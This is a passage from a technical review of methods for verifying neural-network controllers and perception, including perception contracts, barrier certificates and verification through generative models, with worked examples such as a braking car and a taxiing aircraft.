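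Verifying that network is difficult. In continuous time, the usual test uses the derivative of B to show that the system cannot cross the boundary outwards, but a ReLU network has corners where no derivative exists. According to *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), the most computationally intensive step of an earlier method is enumerating every combination of linear pieces that meet on the boundary. Teuber and colleagues reported in 2024 that comparable methods for unlimited time had not gone beyond networks of 30 neurons. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) still lists two weaknesses in most work on learned barriers for controllers: it assumes full knowledge of the system, and it relies on SMT solvers that scale poorly to deep networks.

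Several newer methods try to avoid those solvers. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses CROWN-style bounds. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, combine training and verification by using a loss that bounds the violation of every barrier condition over whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) needs no barrier network. It transforms the state space and uses α,β-CROWN to check that one step maps a chosen box in the new space into itself. Transforming the box back gives an invariant in the original coordinates.

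Someone still has to find a suitable invariant set. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a controller to keep the system inside a set chosen in advance, but notes that some sets cannot be made invariant and that it is unclear how to construct a suitable one for general dynamics. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) approximates the largest set that some controller could keep the system inside. An engineer could use this as a candidate, though the system may still leave it under a particular network. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the set and an SMT solver or the theorem prover Lean checks it. A bad proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, as long as the checker is sound and the problem is stated correctly.

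### Trusting the model

An unlimited-time proof is about equations of motion, so someone has to establish that those equations describe the real machine. Prebet and colleagues found a mismatch even between their equations and a simulator. They proved an envelope for a car following another on a highway, based on the written specification of a public case study. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator as supplied, "brake" lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would accelerate to 15.

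The researchers retrained the network to control acceleration directly, and verification returned 14,917 counterexample regions. They then trained a smaller network in traffic with more sudden braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, yet verification returned 11,059 regions, and simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic. In 181 of the ordinary-traffic simulations, the car crashed even if it braked as hard as it could, which the dL proof rules out. These crashes occurred because the simulator advances the cars in discrete time steps, and they disappeared with finer steps. The equations were right and the simulator was wrong in this case, but the researchers acknowledge that the reverse can happen.

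*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours. The invariant is that the concentration in the blood stays below a toxic limit. If the concentration is c when a dose is due, the network must choose a dose whose peak contribution is at most the limit minus c. Earlier doses are already past their peaks, so the total stays below the limit until the next dose. Because the peak is proportional to the dose, the condition on the network is linear, and the verifier Marabou can check it. The theorem prover Rocq handles the exponential curves and the induction over doses.

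The patient model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume, which Sirman and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Rocq also accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom rather than checking a proof of it. Marabou could not handle the form of inequality needed, so the version it checks requires a dose above zero even when the concentration is exactly at the limit. The argument is therefore sound only if the equipment treats tiny doses as zero. The theorem's running total, as printed, includes only doses that the controller has given. Drug already in the blood at the start affects the first dose but is then left out of the calculation. Including it should need only a small change to the induction, but a proof checker cannot detect the omission.

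### Accurate inputs

The VerticalCAS and cruise-control proofs assume that the network receives the true state. Sensor error can be added to the query as an extra variable, as x̂ is for the braking car, but the proof then depends on the real sensor's error never exceeding the assumed bound. If the braking car's camera can be off by 2.5 metres instead of 0.5, x ≥ 1 is no longer invariant, and neither is any other set of distances that excludes a collision. A car 0.4 metres from the obstacle could get an estimate of 2.9 metres and drive into it at 0.45 metres per second. Repeated overestimates of 2.5 metres would bring a car that started further away to that point.

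## Writing and testing a contract for perception

The proofs so far have assumed a bound on sensor error, such as 0.5 metres for the braking car's camera. When an image network produces the estimate, someone has to choose that bound and then test whether the real camera and network stay within it.

Image networks rarely have a specification that defines the correct output for each input. ACAS Xu receives distances and angles, so an engineer can write down what it should do when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. A lane-detection network receives pixel intensities, and nobody can list the combinations of pixels that show a lane whose centre is 40 centimetres to the left. Local robustness doesn't show that the output is correct, because a network can give the same wrong answer for every image close to a sample.

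The requirement on the vehicle, that it stay in its lane, is much easier to write. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes approximating the perception component as the practical approach because this moves the problem from images to a few state variables. A perception contract is such an approximation, chosen to fit the requirement on the vehicle.

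### Conformance and correctness

Let M(x) be the set of estimates that a perception contract M allows in the true state x. Let h(x, e) be the estimate that the camera and network together produce in state x and environment e, where e describes conditions such as light and fog. Let g be the controller, f the dynamics and R an inductive invariant of the system with perfect perception. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, require two things of M:

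- Conformance: for every x in R and every listed environment e, h(x, e) is in M(x).
- Correctness: for every x in R and every estimate y in M(x), f(x, g(y)) is in R.

If correctness and conformance both hold, R is also an inductive invariant of the system with the real camera and network, so the system never leaves R. The controller appears only in the correctness condition and the network only in the conformance condition, so after retraining the network an engineer only has to recheck conformance.

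Each condition is trivial to meet alone. Any camera conforms if M allows every possible estimate, but the controller will not be safe for all of those estimates. Correctness holds if M allows only the exact true value, but then no real camera conforms.

For the braking car, R is x ≥ 1 and the contract is M(x) = [x − 0.5, x + 0.5]. The car preserves R whenever x̂ ≤ 2x. Since x + 0.5 ≤ 2x whenever x ≥ 0.5, which R guarantees, every estimate that the contract allows is safe. This completes the correctness proof without any knowledge of the camera. Whether the camera meets the contract depends on the lens, the weather and the network, and can't be proved algebraically.

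The weakest assumption, x̂ ≤ 2x, is also the most lenient contract that preserves R. A narrower contract can let us prove more. If x̂ stays within [x − 0.5, x + 0.5], for example, the car keeps moving whenever it is more than 2.5 metres from the obstacle, which x̂ ≤ 2x does not guarantee. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) points out that the most lenient contract for a realistic vehicle may also be too complicated to write in a reasonable logic.

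The drawback of a narrower contract is that breaking it may be harmless. If fog raises the camera's error to 0.7 metres, the camera no longer conforms, but x + 0.7 is still below 2x at every distance from 1 metre upwards.

### Fitting a contract to a lane-keeping car

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed the main methods for building perception contracts from data. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in 512 × 256 pixel images. Other software then uses the markings to estimate the vehicle's distance from the lane centre and its heading error, and a standard controller steers using these estimates.

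The car starts within 1.2 metres of the lane centre and 15° of the lane's direction, and it must stay within 2 metres of the centre. The invariant is that the tracking error never increases. This error is the length of the vector formed by the distance from the centre (in metres) and the heading error (in radians). It is at most 1.23 at the start, so if the invariant holds, the car stays within 1.23 metres of the centre.

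Hsieh and colleagues divide the range of distances and headings into 40, 80 or 160 parts and build the contract separately for each part:

1. Run the perception software on images with known true values, and fit a linear function from the true values to the estimates. This function gives the centre of M(x), and it takes account of any consistent bias in the network.
2. Use an optimisation solver to find the estimate closest to the centre that would make the tracking error grow.
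3. Set the radius of M(x) just below that distance.
4. Insert the contract into the C code for the controller and the car's motion, and use the program verifier CBMC to confirm that the code keeps the invariant.
5. Collect at least 300 test images for the part and count how many of the estimates fall inside M(x).

Suppose the braking car's camera overestimates the distance x by about 10%, so the centre is 1.1x. Estimates above 2x are unsafe, which leaves a gap of 0.9x. For distances from 10 to 20 metres, the gap is smallest at 10 metres, where it is 9 metres, so the radius is just under 9 metres. For distances from 1 to 2 metres, the radius is just under 0.9 metres.

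The radius comes entirely from the safety requirement, so the contract is correct by construction, whether or not the network conforms to it. The test images covered roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. In some parts of the state space, Hsieh and colleagues could conclude with 90% confidence that more than 90% of estimates conform to the contract. That confidence applies to each part separately, so as many as 16 of the 160 bounds could be expected to be wrong.

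Conformance was low where the car is safest, near the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead. The tracking error there is almost zero, so nearly any inaccuracy makes it grow, and the safe radius shrinks to almost nothing. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, an earlier version of the study, attributes the low conformance in such regions to the strong invariant. A car can stay in its lane without getting closer to the centre at every step, so Astorga and colleagues required it to approach the centre only when it is far enough away. Their algorithm could then find a contract.

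That algorithm also changes the shape of the contract, from a ball in each part to a decision tree over true values and estimates. It starts from labelled images on which the network's estimates are known to preserve the invariant. A learner proposes a tree that allows all of these estimates, and a logic solver searches for some other allowed estimate that would break the invariant. If the solver finds one, the learner has to exclude it and try again. One resulting contract, for a single region, is:

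if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415; otherwise θ + ψ < 0.132

Here y and θ are the true distance and heading, and d and ψ are the estimates. For a given true position, the conditions in both branches set only upper limits on the estimates, much as x̂ ≤ 2x does. Astorga and colleagues doubt that a person could have written such a contract, since nobody can predict the errors a network will make in each region. They report that their contracts also fitted images from later runs of the lane-keeping car and of a robot that drives between rows of crops.

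### Finding the conditions for a safe landing

In the lane-keeping study, the researchers chose the environments in advance. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, developed an algorithm, DaRePC, that searches for environments in which the system is safe. It needs one nominal environment in which the system is known to work, and proceeds as follows:

1. Sample states and environments, run the perception software on them, and fit a contract. Ordinary regression gives the centre of each set. Quantile regression gives the radius, which is just large enough to include a chosen share of the samples.
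2. Compute the states that the system can reach if perception may return anything the contract allows.
3. If these states all meet the safety requirement, return the contract and the list of environments.
4. If at some moment they all violate it, return the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, split the starting states, drop environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, and go back to step 1.

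The radius now comes from the data, so the algorithm controls conformance first and then checks correctness.

Li and colleagues applied it to two simulated aircraft running real perception code. One is a fixed-wing aircraft that begins its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres above the ground. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and the software uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft must stay inside a series of progressively smaller boxes along the approach. The other is a racing drone that flies through a sequence of gates and locates itself by comparing camera images with a model of the room.

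| | Landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Environmental variables | Ambient light, sun angle | Ambient light, fog |
| Target for conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Measured conformance | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Simulated runs in accepted environments that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Conformance during those runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Simulated runs in rejected environments that violated the requirement | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

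For the drone, the accepted environments form a region around clear air and bright light. The landing results are less predictable. On a scale where 1.0 is normal ambient light, DaRePC rejected many environments below 0.6 and above 1.15. It also rejected nearly normal light (0.95 to 1.1) when the sun was at an angle of 14° to 23°, because glare hides the runway points from the network. But when ambient light is only 0.4 to 0.6, sun at the same angles makes up for the dimness and the landing succeeds. An operating domain defined by one range for light and another for sun angle would either include the glare conditions or exclude dim conditions that are safe.

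The safe result also depends on the starting position. It covers heights from 118 to 122 metres. For a larger starting area, with heights from 100 to 140 metres, DaRePC returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from it failed.

The sample-size formula gives about 34,500 as the number of samples needed to show, with 99.9% confidence, that true conformance is at most one percentage point below the measured figure. Li and colleagues used 40,000. But the formula assumes the contract is fixed before sampling, whereas DaRePC fits the contract to the samples. This probably makes little difference, because there are so many samples and the regression is simple.

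The target matters more, because a lower target gives smaller sets, which make correctness easier to prove. Li and colleagues set the drone's target at only 70% because its perception is so sensitive to conditions. Their correctness result for the drone covers only estimates inside the contract, and more than a quarter of the sampled estimates fell outside it.

### Inverse contracts

A vehicle in operation can't check whether an estimate lies in M(x), because it doesn't know x, but it can use the contract in the other direction. An inverse contract maps an estimate y to the set of true states that could have produced it:

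M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}

For the braking car, an estimate of 12 metres means the obstacle is between 11.5 and 12.5 metres away, and a cautious controller would plan for 11.5.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a small network to produce such sets for a real quadcopter. The quadcopter must land on a pad, which it locates by photographing a printed marker. For each position estimate, the network returns an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. The training loss penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position. It also penalises large ellipsoids, because otherwise the network could always return one that covers the whole room.

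The quadcopter lands if the ellipsoid fits into a box of 10 × 10 × 5 centimetres. Otherwise it flies to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measures again. It landed correctly in all ten runs, while the same program without the learned ellipsoids failed in nine out of ten.

In tests, the true position fell outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements. (Sun and colleagues describe roughly 300 measurements, but a single miss in 300 would be 0.33%, so the test set was presumably larger.) When they increased the camera's buffer from one image to five, the software used older images and the miss rate rose to 11.05%. The camera, marker and detection software had not changed, so conformance tests have to cover every setting between the lens and the controller.

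A controller can also use an inverse contract to correct its estimates. In driving simulations, Miao and colleagues made 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios safe this way. In the other 12, they found true states outside the inverse contract. On separate test data, the contract contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

### Proved correctness, tested conformance

The main weakness of perception contracts is that researchers prove correctness but usually only test conformance. Hsieh and colleagues write that formally linking their contract to the real perception software is well beyond available verification techniques. Astorga and colleagues consider such a proof impossible because there is no formal account of which images belong to which true state.

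The safety theorem needs every estimate to conform, and a high conformance rate is no substitute. Suppose the braking car's camera is accurate to within 0.5 metres 92% of the time and reads 2.5 metres too long the other 8%. The contract [x − 0.5, x + 0.5] is still correct. A car standing 2 metres from the obstacle will nevertheless hit it after three of the long readings, however far apart they occur:

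- The first gives an estimate of 4.5 metres, and the car moves to 0.75 metres.
- The second gives 3.25 metres, and the car moves to 0.125 metres.
- The third gives 2.625 metres, and the car drives into the obstacle.

At one estimate per second, three such readings take about 38 seconds to occur on average. Widening the contract to [x − 2.5, x + 2.5] would make the camera conform, but the contract would no longer be correct.

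The landing study has the same gap between theorem and test. During the 30 successful landings, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, an average of nearly 14 per landing. The theorem's premise was therefore false in at least some of these runs, and one run left the set of states that the analysis had computed as reachable, though it still landed safely. The landings are good evidence for the system, but the evidence comes from testing rather than proof, and 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

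A conformance rate also depends on which states and environments the testers sample. Hsieh and colleagues sampled uniformly in a simulator, and they warn against reading the result as a probability that the system is safe, because conditions on real roads aren't uniformly distributed. Li and colleagues likewise say that their results hold only while operating conditions follow the distribution they sampled.

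Proponents reply that a contract lets engineers test a component that has no specification. In Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, the roboticist Luca Carlone says, "You don't need perfect perception." Perception only has to be good enough to keep the system safe, and the contract defines what good enough means for each state. A contract can also expose dangerous estimates that a road test would miss. For example, a car on a dry road may stay in its lane despite an estimate that would have made it crash on a wet one. An engineer who only checks whether the car stays in its lane will count that run as a success, even though the estimate violates a contract that covers both surfaces.

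This is a convincing case for testing against a contract rather than against average accuracy, but it does not prove that the network conforms to the contract. Mitra goes further in the same article and says that one can "prove numerically" that a network's uncertainty stays within certain bounds. His group's papers make a weaker claim, because they estimate conformance from samples. A safety case that relies on a contract should therefore present correctness as a theorem and conformance as a test result, and report the conditions sampled and the number of violations.

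Two papers from 2025 try to strengthen the evidence for conformance. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extend the method from staying inside a safe set to converging on a desired path, and use it to find suitable operating domains. Their landing study uses Google Earth images as well as rendered ones, so the test no longer depends entirely on simulated images of runways. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats the environment as an unknown probability distribution. Its method builds a model of perception from sampled runs, derives a safety guarantee from that model, and then separately checks whether the guarantee still holds where the system will operate. This check addresses the change in conditions that Li and colleagues left open in 2023.

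Proving conformance requires a mathematical description of the images. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, construct a map from states to images and bound its output, accounting for uncertainty from geometric distortions. They prove that the resulting analysis covers every state the system can reach. As with Yang and Rinard's tiles for the painted road, the proof applies to a real camera only if the camera's images lie within the computed bounds.

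## Verifying image networks over the outputs of a generative model

Local robustness covers a ball of images around one sample, in which each pixel may change by at most ε. Such balls poorly represent how camera images change in practice. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the camera moves so that a white line on dark asphalt shifts by one pixel. The pixels along the edges of the line change by almost 1. The new image is therefore outside a ball with ε = 0.1, and any ball large enough to include it would also include nearly every possible image.

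Changes in lighting cause a different problem. If a cloud darkens the whole scene by 0.2, the ball must have ε = 0.2 to include the darkened image. It then also includes every image in which some pixels are 0.2 lighter and others 0.2 darker. A network may fail on some of these images even though no camera would produce them.

Viewpoint, light and weather change many pixels at once, but a few variables can describe how. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, proposed verifying the network over those variables instead of over pixels. (The first author is again Sydney Katz.)

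### Joining a generator to the network

The method needs a generative model g(s, z) that turns a state s and some latent variables z into an image. The latent variables stand for whatever else varies between images taken in the same state. They usually have no assigned meaning, and training determines what each one does. The generator's output has the same format as the input of the network under test, c, so an engineer can join the two into one network:

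h(s, z) = c(g(s, z))

The joined network has only a few inputs, and a verifier can treat it like any other network, so the cells and reachability analysis from the earlier sections also apply to it.

For the braking car, suppose the obstacle is 2 metres wide and appears 200/x pixels wide in the image when it is x metres away. To keep the example small, let the "image" be just this width, w, and let the perception component return x̂ = 200/w. Haze blurs the edges and changes the width by up to 10%, so the generator is

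g(x, z) = (200/x) · (1 + 0.1z), with z from −1 to 1

The joined function gives x̂ = x/(1 + 0.1z), which is at most x/0.9, or about 1.11x. The car is safe whenever x̂ ≤ 2x, so it doesn't hit the obstacle for any image the generator can produce.

Now suppose mud on the lens hides 60% of the obstacle. The visible width is 80/x pixels, so the estimated distance is 2.5x. At 4 metres the estimate is 10 metres, so the network sets the speed to 4 metres per second and the car reaches the obstacle. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because no z between −1 and 1 produces a width of 80/x.

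### The taxiing aircraft

Katz and colleagues applied the method to the TaxiNet task, with a much smaller network than the 24-layer one described earlier. The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and steers at an angle of −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the distance from the centre line and θ the heading error, both as estimated by the network. They proceeded as follows:

1. Collect images. The flight simulator X-Plane 11 supplied 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centre line and up to 30° off its direction. The researchers reduced each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels, the format that the network takes.
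2. Train a generator. They used a conditional generative adversarial network, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to classify images as real or generated, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator's inputs are p, θ and two latent variables. The latent variables are there mainly to account for position along the runway, which determines how much of a centre-line dash is in view.
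3. Simplify the generator. Most verifiers need plain ReLU layers, so they trained a network with four hidden layers of 256 units to reproduce the first generator's images.
4. Join the networks. The result has 4 inputs instead of 128 pixels.
5. Certify the cells. They divided the range of p and θ into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a branch-and-bound verifier found the lowest and highest steering angle for any state in the cell and any latent values.
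6. Follow the cells through the dynamics.

They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as the initial heading error is fairly small. The undecided cells on the runway are near its edges with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn. They also proved that from anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10°, the aircraft gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there indefinitely, because the final set of cells is an inductive invariant.

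The generator's latent variables originally ranged from −1 to 1, but values near the limits often produced images with visible flaws. The researchers therefore cut the range to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the latent space from the proof. This is reasonable if the removed images are unrealistic, and the cut barely changed the researchers' measure of how well the generator matches the training images. But shrinking the range also makes the property easier to prove, so anyone judging such an argument should ask for the reason behind every restriction.

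The other decision was how to train the simplified generator. One version, trained directly against the discriminator, produced only views of the gaps between dashes. This failure, called mode collapse, is common because the training penalises a generator for unrealistic images but not for leaving out kinds of image. A proof over that generator would have been valid but would have covered hardly any images containing a dash. The researchers noticed the problem and used the other version.

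### Composing and unrolling the control loop

The reachability analysis in the taxiing study was very pessimistic. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) traces this to two errors. The analysis combined the highest steering angle in a cell with the highest heading error, although the controller steers the other way when the heading error is high. It also rounded to whole cells after every decision.

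To reduce the first error, they compose the generator, controller and dynamics, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly and keeps track of which steering angles go with which headings. To reduce the second, they unroll the loop by joining several copies of the composed network, so that rounding happens less often. The latent variables can take new values at each step, so each extra step adds two inputs to the taxiing problem.

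| | Original method | Composed, one step | Composed, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one cell after two decisions | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final region around the centre line | 661 | 383 | 240 |

Composition did not work with every tool. The dynamics contain the tangent of the steering angle, which goes to infinity at 90°. The first rough bounds from α,β-CROWN on the steering angle extended past 90°, so the bounds on the next state were infinite. Cai and colleagues instead used nnenum, which computes the network's outputs exactly and keeps their relation to the inputs.

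They then tested the method on a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle, with images 24 times larger than the taxiing images. One version of the generator and controller has eight convolutional layers, and another adds attention layers like those in a transformer. The state space has 10,000 cells. At 20 decisions per second, simulations of the convolutional version found unsafe runs from 3,463 cells. Of the remaining 6,537, the analysis proved none safe with one step, 384 with two and 2,669 with three. Rounding causes most of the undecided cells and gets worse when decisions are more frequent. The three-step analysis left 7.4% of all cells undecided at 10 decisions per second and 3.5% at 5 per second, although the car braked slightly worse. For the transformer version, three steps left 7.8% undecided.

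The braking result covers less variation than the size of the networks suggests. Its generator has four latent variables, each limited to ±0.01. Unless the images are extremely sensitive to these variables, the proof covers little more than one image for each distance. Cai and colleagues say that wider latent ranges, more latent variables and sharper images will need better scaling.

### Geometric camera models

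An engineer can write the generator as a formula instead of training it. In the simplest geometric model, the pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and x metres ahead appears fX/x pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. The braking car's formula uses this model with f = 100, so an obstacle 2 metres wide appears 200/x pixels wide. The tiles that Yang and Rinard used for their painted road also depend on a geometric model.

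A hand-written geometric model cannot suffer from mode collapse, and people can check it line by line, but somebody has to specify the shape and brightness of everything in view. Katz and colleagues object that an exact mapping from state to image often doesn't exist for complicated real scenes. Cai and colleagues, citing 2023 work by Habeeb and colleagues, consider geometric models accurate but not applicable to complex scenarios. A geometric model is probably the better choice for runway markings or a printed landing pad, where the important objects are flat and have known dimensions. A learned generator has more to offer when the images must include weather or worn paint.

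### Learning changes to a given image

The taxiing generator produces an image from nothing but a state and latent values. One can instead learn how a given image might change. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator on pairs of images, such as a photograph and the same photograph in fog. For an image u, the learned perturbation set is

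S(u) = {g(z, u) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

The set is again a ball, but in the latent space instead of the pixel space. The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to encode each change as a latent vector and to reproduce the changed image from it. The experiments used small photographs with 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption. With a ball of radius ε = 3.9, a classifier with standard training kept 17.8% accuracy under the worst changes that an attack could find in the set. Training on the corrupted photographs raised this to 37.2%, and training against the learned set raised it to 66.1%. The last classifier had an advantage because it was tested on the same set it was trained against.

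These figures come from attacks, so they are upper limits on the true worst-case accuracy. Wong and Kolter also certify classifiers by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier.

*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) certifies a classifier along a line in latent space instead of over a ball. An encoder maps a photograph of a face and its mirror image to two latent points, and a decoder turns the points on the line between them into pictures of the head at intermediate angles. The aim is to prove that the classifier gives the same answer for all of these pictures. An earlier version of the paper, *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020), explains why most verifiers fail at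 this. Their bounds are convex, and a convex set that contains two images also contains their average, which here is the face looking left superimposed on the face looking right.

The solution is to follow the line itself through the network, splitting it wherever a ReLU switches on or off, because the line bends there. A good decoder produces many pieces, so the method replaces groups of short ones with boxes. This keeps the result sound and lets the method handle networks with nearly 100,000 neurons. If the property fails somewhere on the line, the method can still give guaranteed limits on the fraction of the line where it holds. That fraction is measured along the latent line, though, where equal distances need not correspond to equal turns of the head.

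*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also reduces such a change to one line segment. Its method first adjusts the generator so that each direction in latent space changes one feature of the image, continuously and independently of the others.

### Removing the decoder from the proof

Verifying a decoder takes a lot of computation, and the decoder can also make the result misleading. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) points out that if a decoder cannot reproduce some variation, verification may wrongly suggest that the network is unaffected by it. For example, if every decoded face is clean-shaven, the proof does not cover faces with beards.

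They avoid the decoder by splitting the network under test into its early layers, which extract features, and its final layers, which make the decision. They attach an invertible encoder to the features and define the latent set there. The verifier then only has to run the encoder backwards and check the final layers. They use the decoder only to turn counterexamples into images.

The table shows their results for 100 head-turning queries on a network that classifies faces as male or female:

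| What the verifier analyses | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Average time for a safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and whole network | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder and whole network | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet18 decoder and whole network | 0 | 42 | 58 | none |
| Inverted encoder (32 dimensions) and final layers | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Inverted encoder (192 dimensions) and final layers | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 s |

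The verdicts matter more for a safety argument than the large gain in speed. The queries and the classifier are the same in every row, yet among the methods that completed every query, the number of faces for which the classifier is "safe" ranges from 61 to 99. The verdict depends not only on the classifier but also on the set of images or features used to represent "this head, turning", which differs between methods. Poor pictures from the small decoder may have caused false alarms, or the latent sets in the fourth row may have left out difficult views.

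The proof in the fourth row also covers very little of the classifier, only 64 of about 6,000 ReLUs. If the early layers turn a rotated face into features that lie off the latent line, the proof does not apply to that face. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that the early layers can be regarded as part of an encoder, which every latent method needs. That is true, but here the network under test helps define its own specification, which does not happen in the other methods.

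Latent counterexamples also need checking. For the face network, only 34% of them decoded to pictures that the whole network got wrong, but a short search around each of the others found a real counterexample.

### The gap to real images

The proof shows that, from any starting state in a proved cell and for any sequence of latent values z₀, z₁, z₂, … within ±0.8, the aircraft stays on the runway if the image in state s at step t is exactly g(s, zₜ). This is stricter than necessary in one respect, because the latent values may jump from one end of the range to the other between steps, which real surroundings rarely do. But the theorem does not apply to a run if even one real image differs from every image the generator can produce for that state with latent values within ±0.8.

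The usual measure of the gap is recall, the share of real images that lie in the generator's range. Katz and colleagues don't expect exact matches, so they use the verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce to each training image, then count how many training images have a match within a chosen distance. They use Euclidean distance, so a distance of 1 could mean one pixel changing from black to white or tiny changes across the whole image. In the worst match for their chosen generator, the angle of the runway's edge line was slightly off. The version with mode collapse had larger distances overall, and its worst match was missing part of a dash.

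So recall can reveal a bad generator. But it is weak evidence about an aircraft, because the "real" images came from a simulator and the generator had already trained on them. The paper lists other weather conditions and times of day as future work.

Held-out data, which the generator was not trained on, gives a better test. Wong and Kolter report an average approximation error of 0.005 on held-out image corruptions and 0.006 on held-out photographs of real scenes under different lighting. They also prove that the error for a pair of images is small if the trained model fits that pair well. This theorem gives no assurance about kinds of change missing from the data. Coverage also depends on ε, since the ball contains the latent encodings of only half the corruptions at ε = 3.9 and three quarters at ε = 10.2. The accuracy of the classifier trained against the learned set fell from 66.1% at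 the smaller ε to 55.6% at the larger, so wider coverage makes the property harder to satisfy.

Hanspal and Lomuscio render images of computer models of objects at intermediate angles, encode the images, and measure how far the encodings lie in the latent space from the line that the verifier checked. Most encodings were much closer to the line than those from an untrained encoder, but they were not on it.

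An engineer can include such a distance in the proof by having the verifier check c(g(s, z) + δ) for every disturbance δ of size up to r. The result then covers every image within r of the generator's range. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their generator with noise in this way. For the braking car, the narrowest generated obstacle is 180/x pixels wide, so the estimate is at most 200/(180/x − r). This is at most 2x when r ≤ 80/x. The limit on r is 80 pixels at 1 metre but only 0.8 pixels at 100 metres, so a single r for the whole domain can be at most 0.8 pixels. The muddy lens image is 100/x pixels from the nearest generated image, which exceeds the 80/x limit at every x.

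One can also compare estimates instead of images. The generator defines a perception contract, which for each state s allows only the estimates in the set {c(g(s, z))}. A skid mark that the generator cannot reproduce is harmless if the network's estimate still falls in that set. For the aircraft, one would test whether real images from each cell lead to a steering angle between the lowest and highest that the verifier found there. This tests the premise of the safety proof, whereas closeness in pixels does not guarantee a similar estimate.

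Like conformance tests, all these measurements use finite samples, so they can't prove anything about every image a camera can take. If 10,000 independent real images all pass the test, the failure rate under the conditions sampled is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. At one image per second, there could still be an average of one failure every 56 minutes. Even a complete model of the camera and its surroundings would have the same limitation, because it too would have to be compared with real images.

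## Finding the input conditions under which a property holds

When a verifier refutes a property, it returns a single counterexample, which doesn't show where in the region the property still holds. The property could fail on a small part of the region or nearly everywhere. To find where it holds, an engineer can fix the required output and compute the set of inputs that produce it, called the preimage. For the braking car, the speed ReLU(0.5x̂ − 1) is at most 5 exactly when x̂ ≤ 12, so the preimage of "v ≤ 5" is every estimate up to 12 metres.

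### Approximating from inside and outside

Finding exact preimages usually takes too much computation, so most tools approximate them. An under-approximation, such as x̂ ≤ 11 for the car, lies entirely inside the preimage. An over-approximation, such as x̂ ≤ 13, contains all of it.

An under-approximation can serve as a precondition. For example, the condition x̂ ≤ 11 guarantees a speed of at most 5, though it also excludes harmless estimates between 11 and 12. Danger can be ruled out with an over-approximation. If the set x̂ > 11 contains every estimate that leads to a speed above 5, all estimates outside it are safe.

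Confusing the two can be dangerous. Suppose the obstacle is 6 metres away, so the speed must not exceed 5 metres per second, and an engineer uses x̂ ≤ 13 as the precondition. An estimate of 13 satisfies this precondition, but the car drives at 5.5 metres per second and ends up half a metre from the obstacle, when it should be at least 1 metre away.

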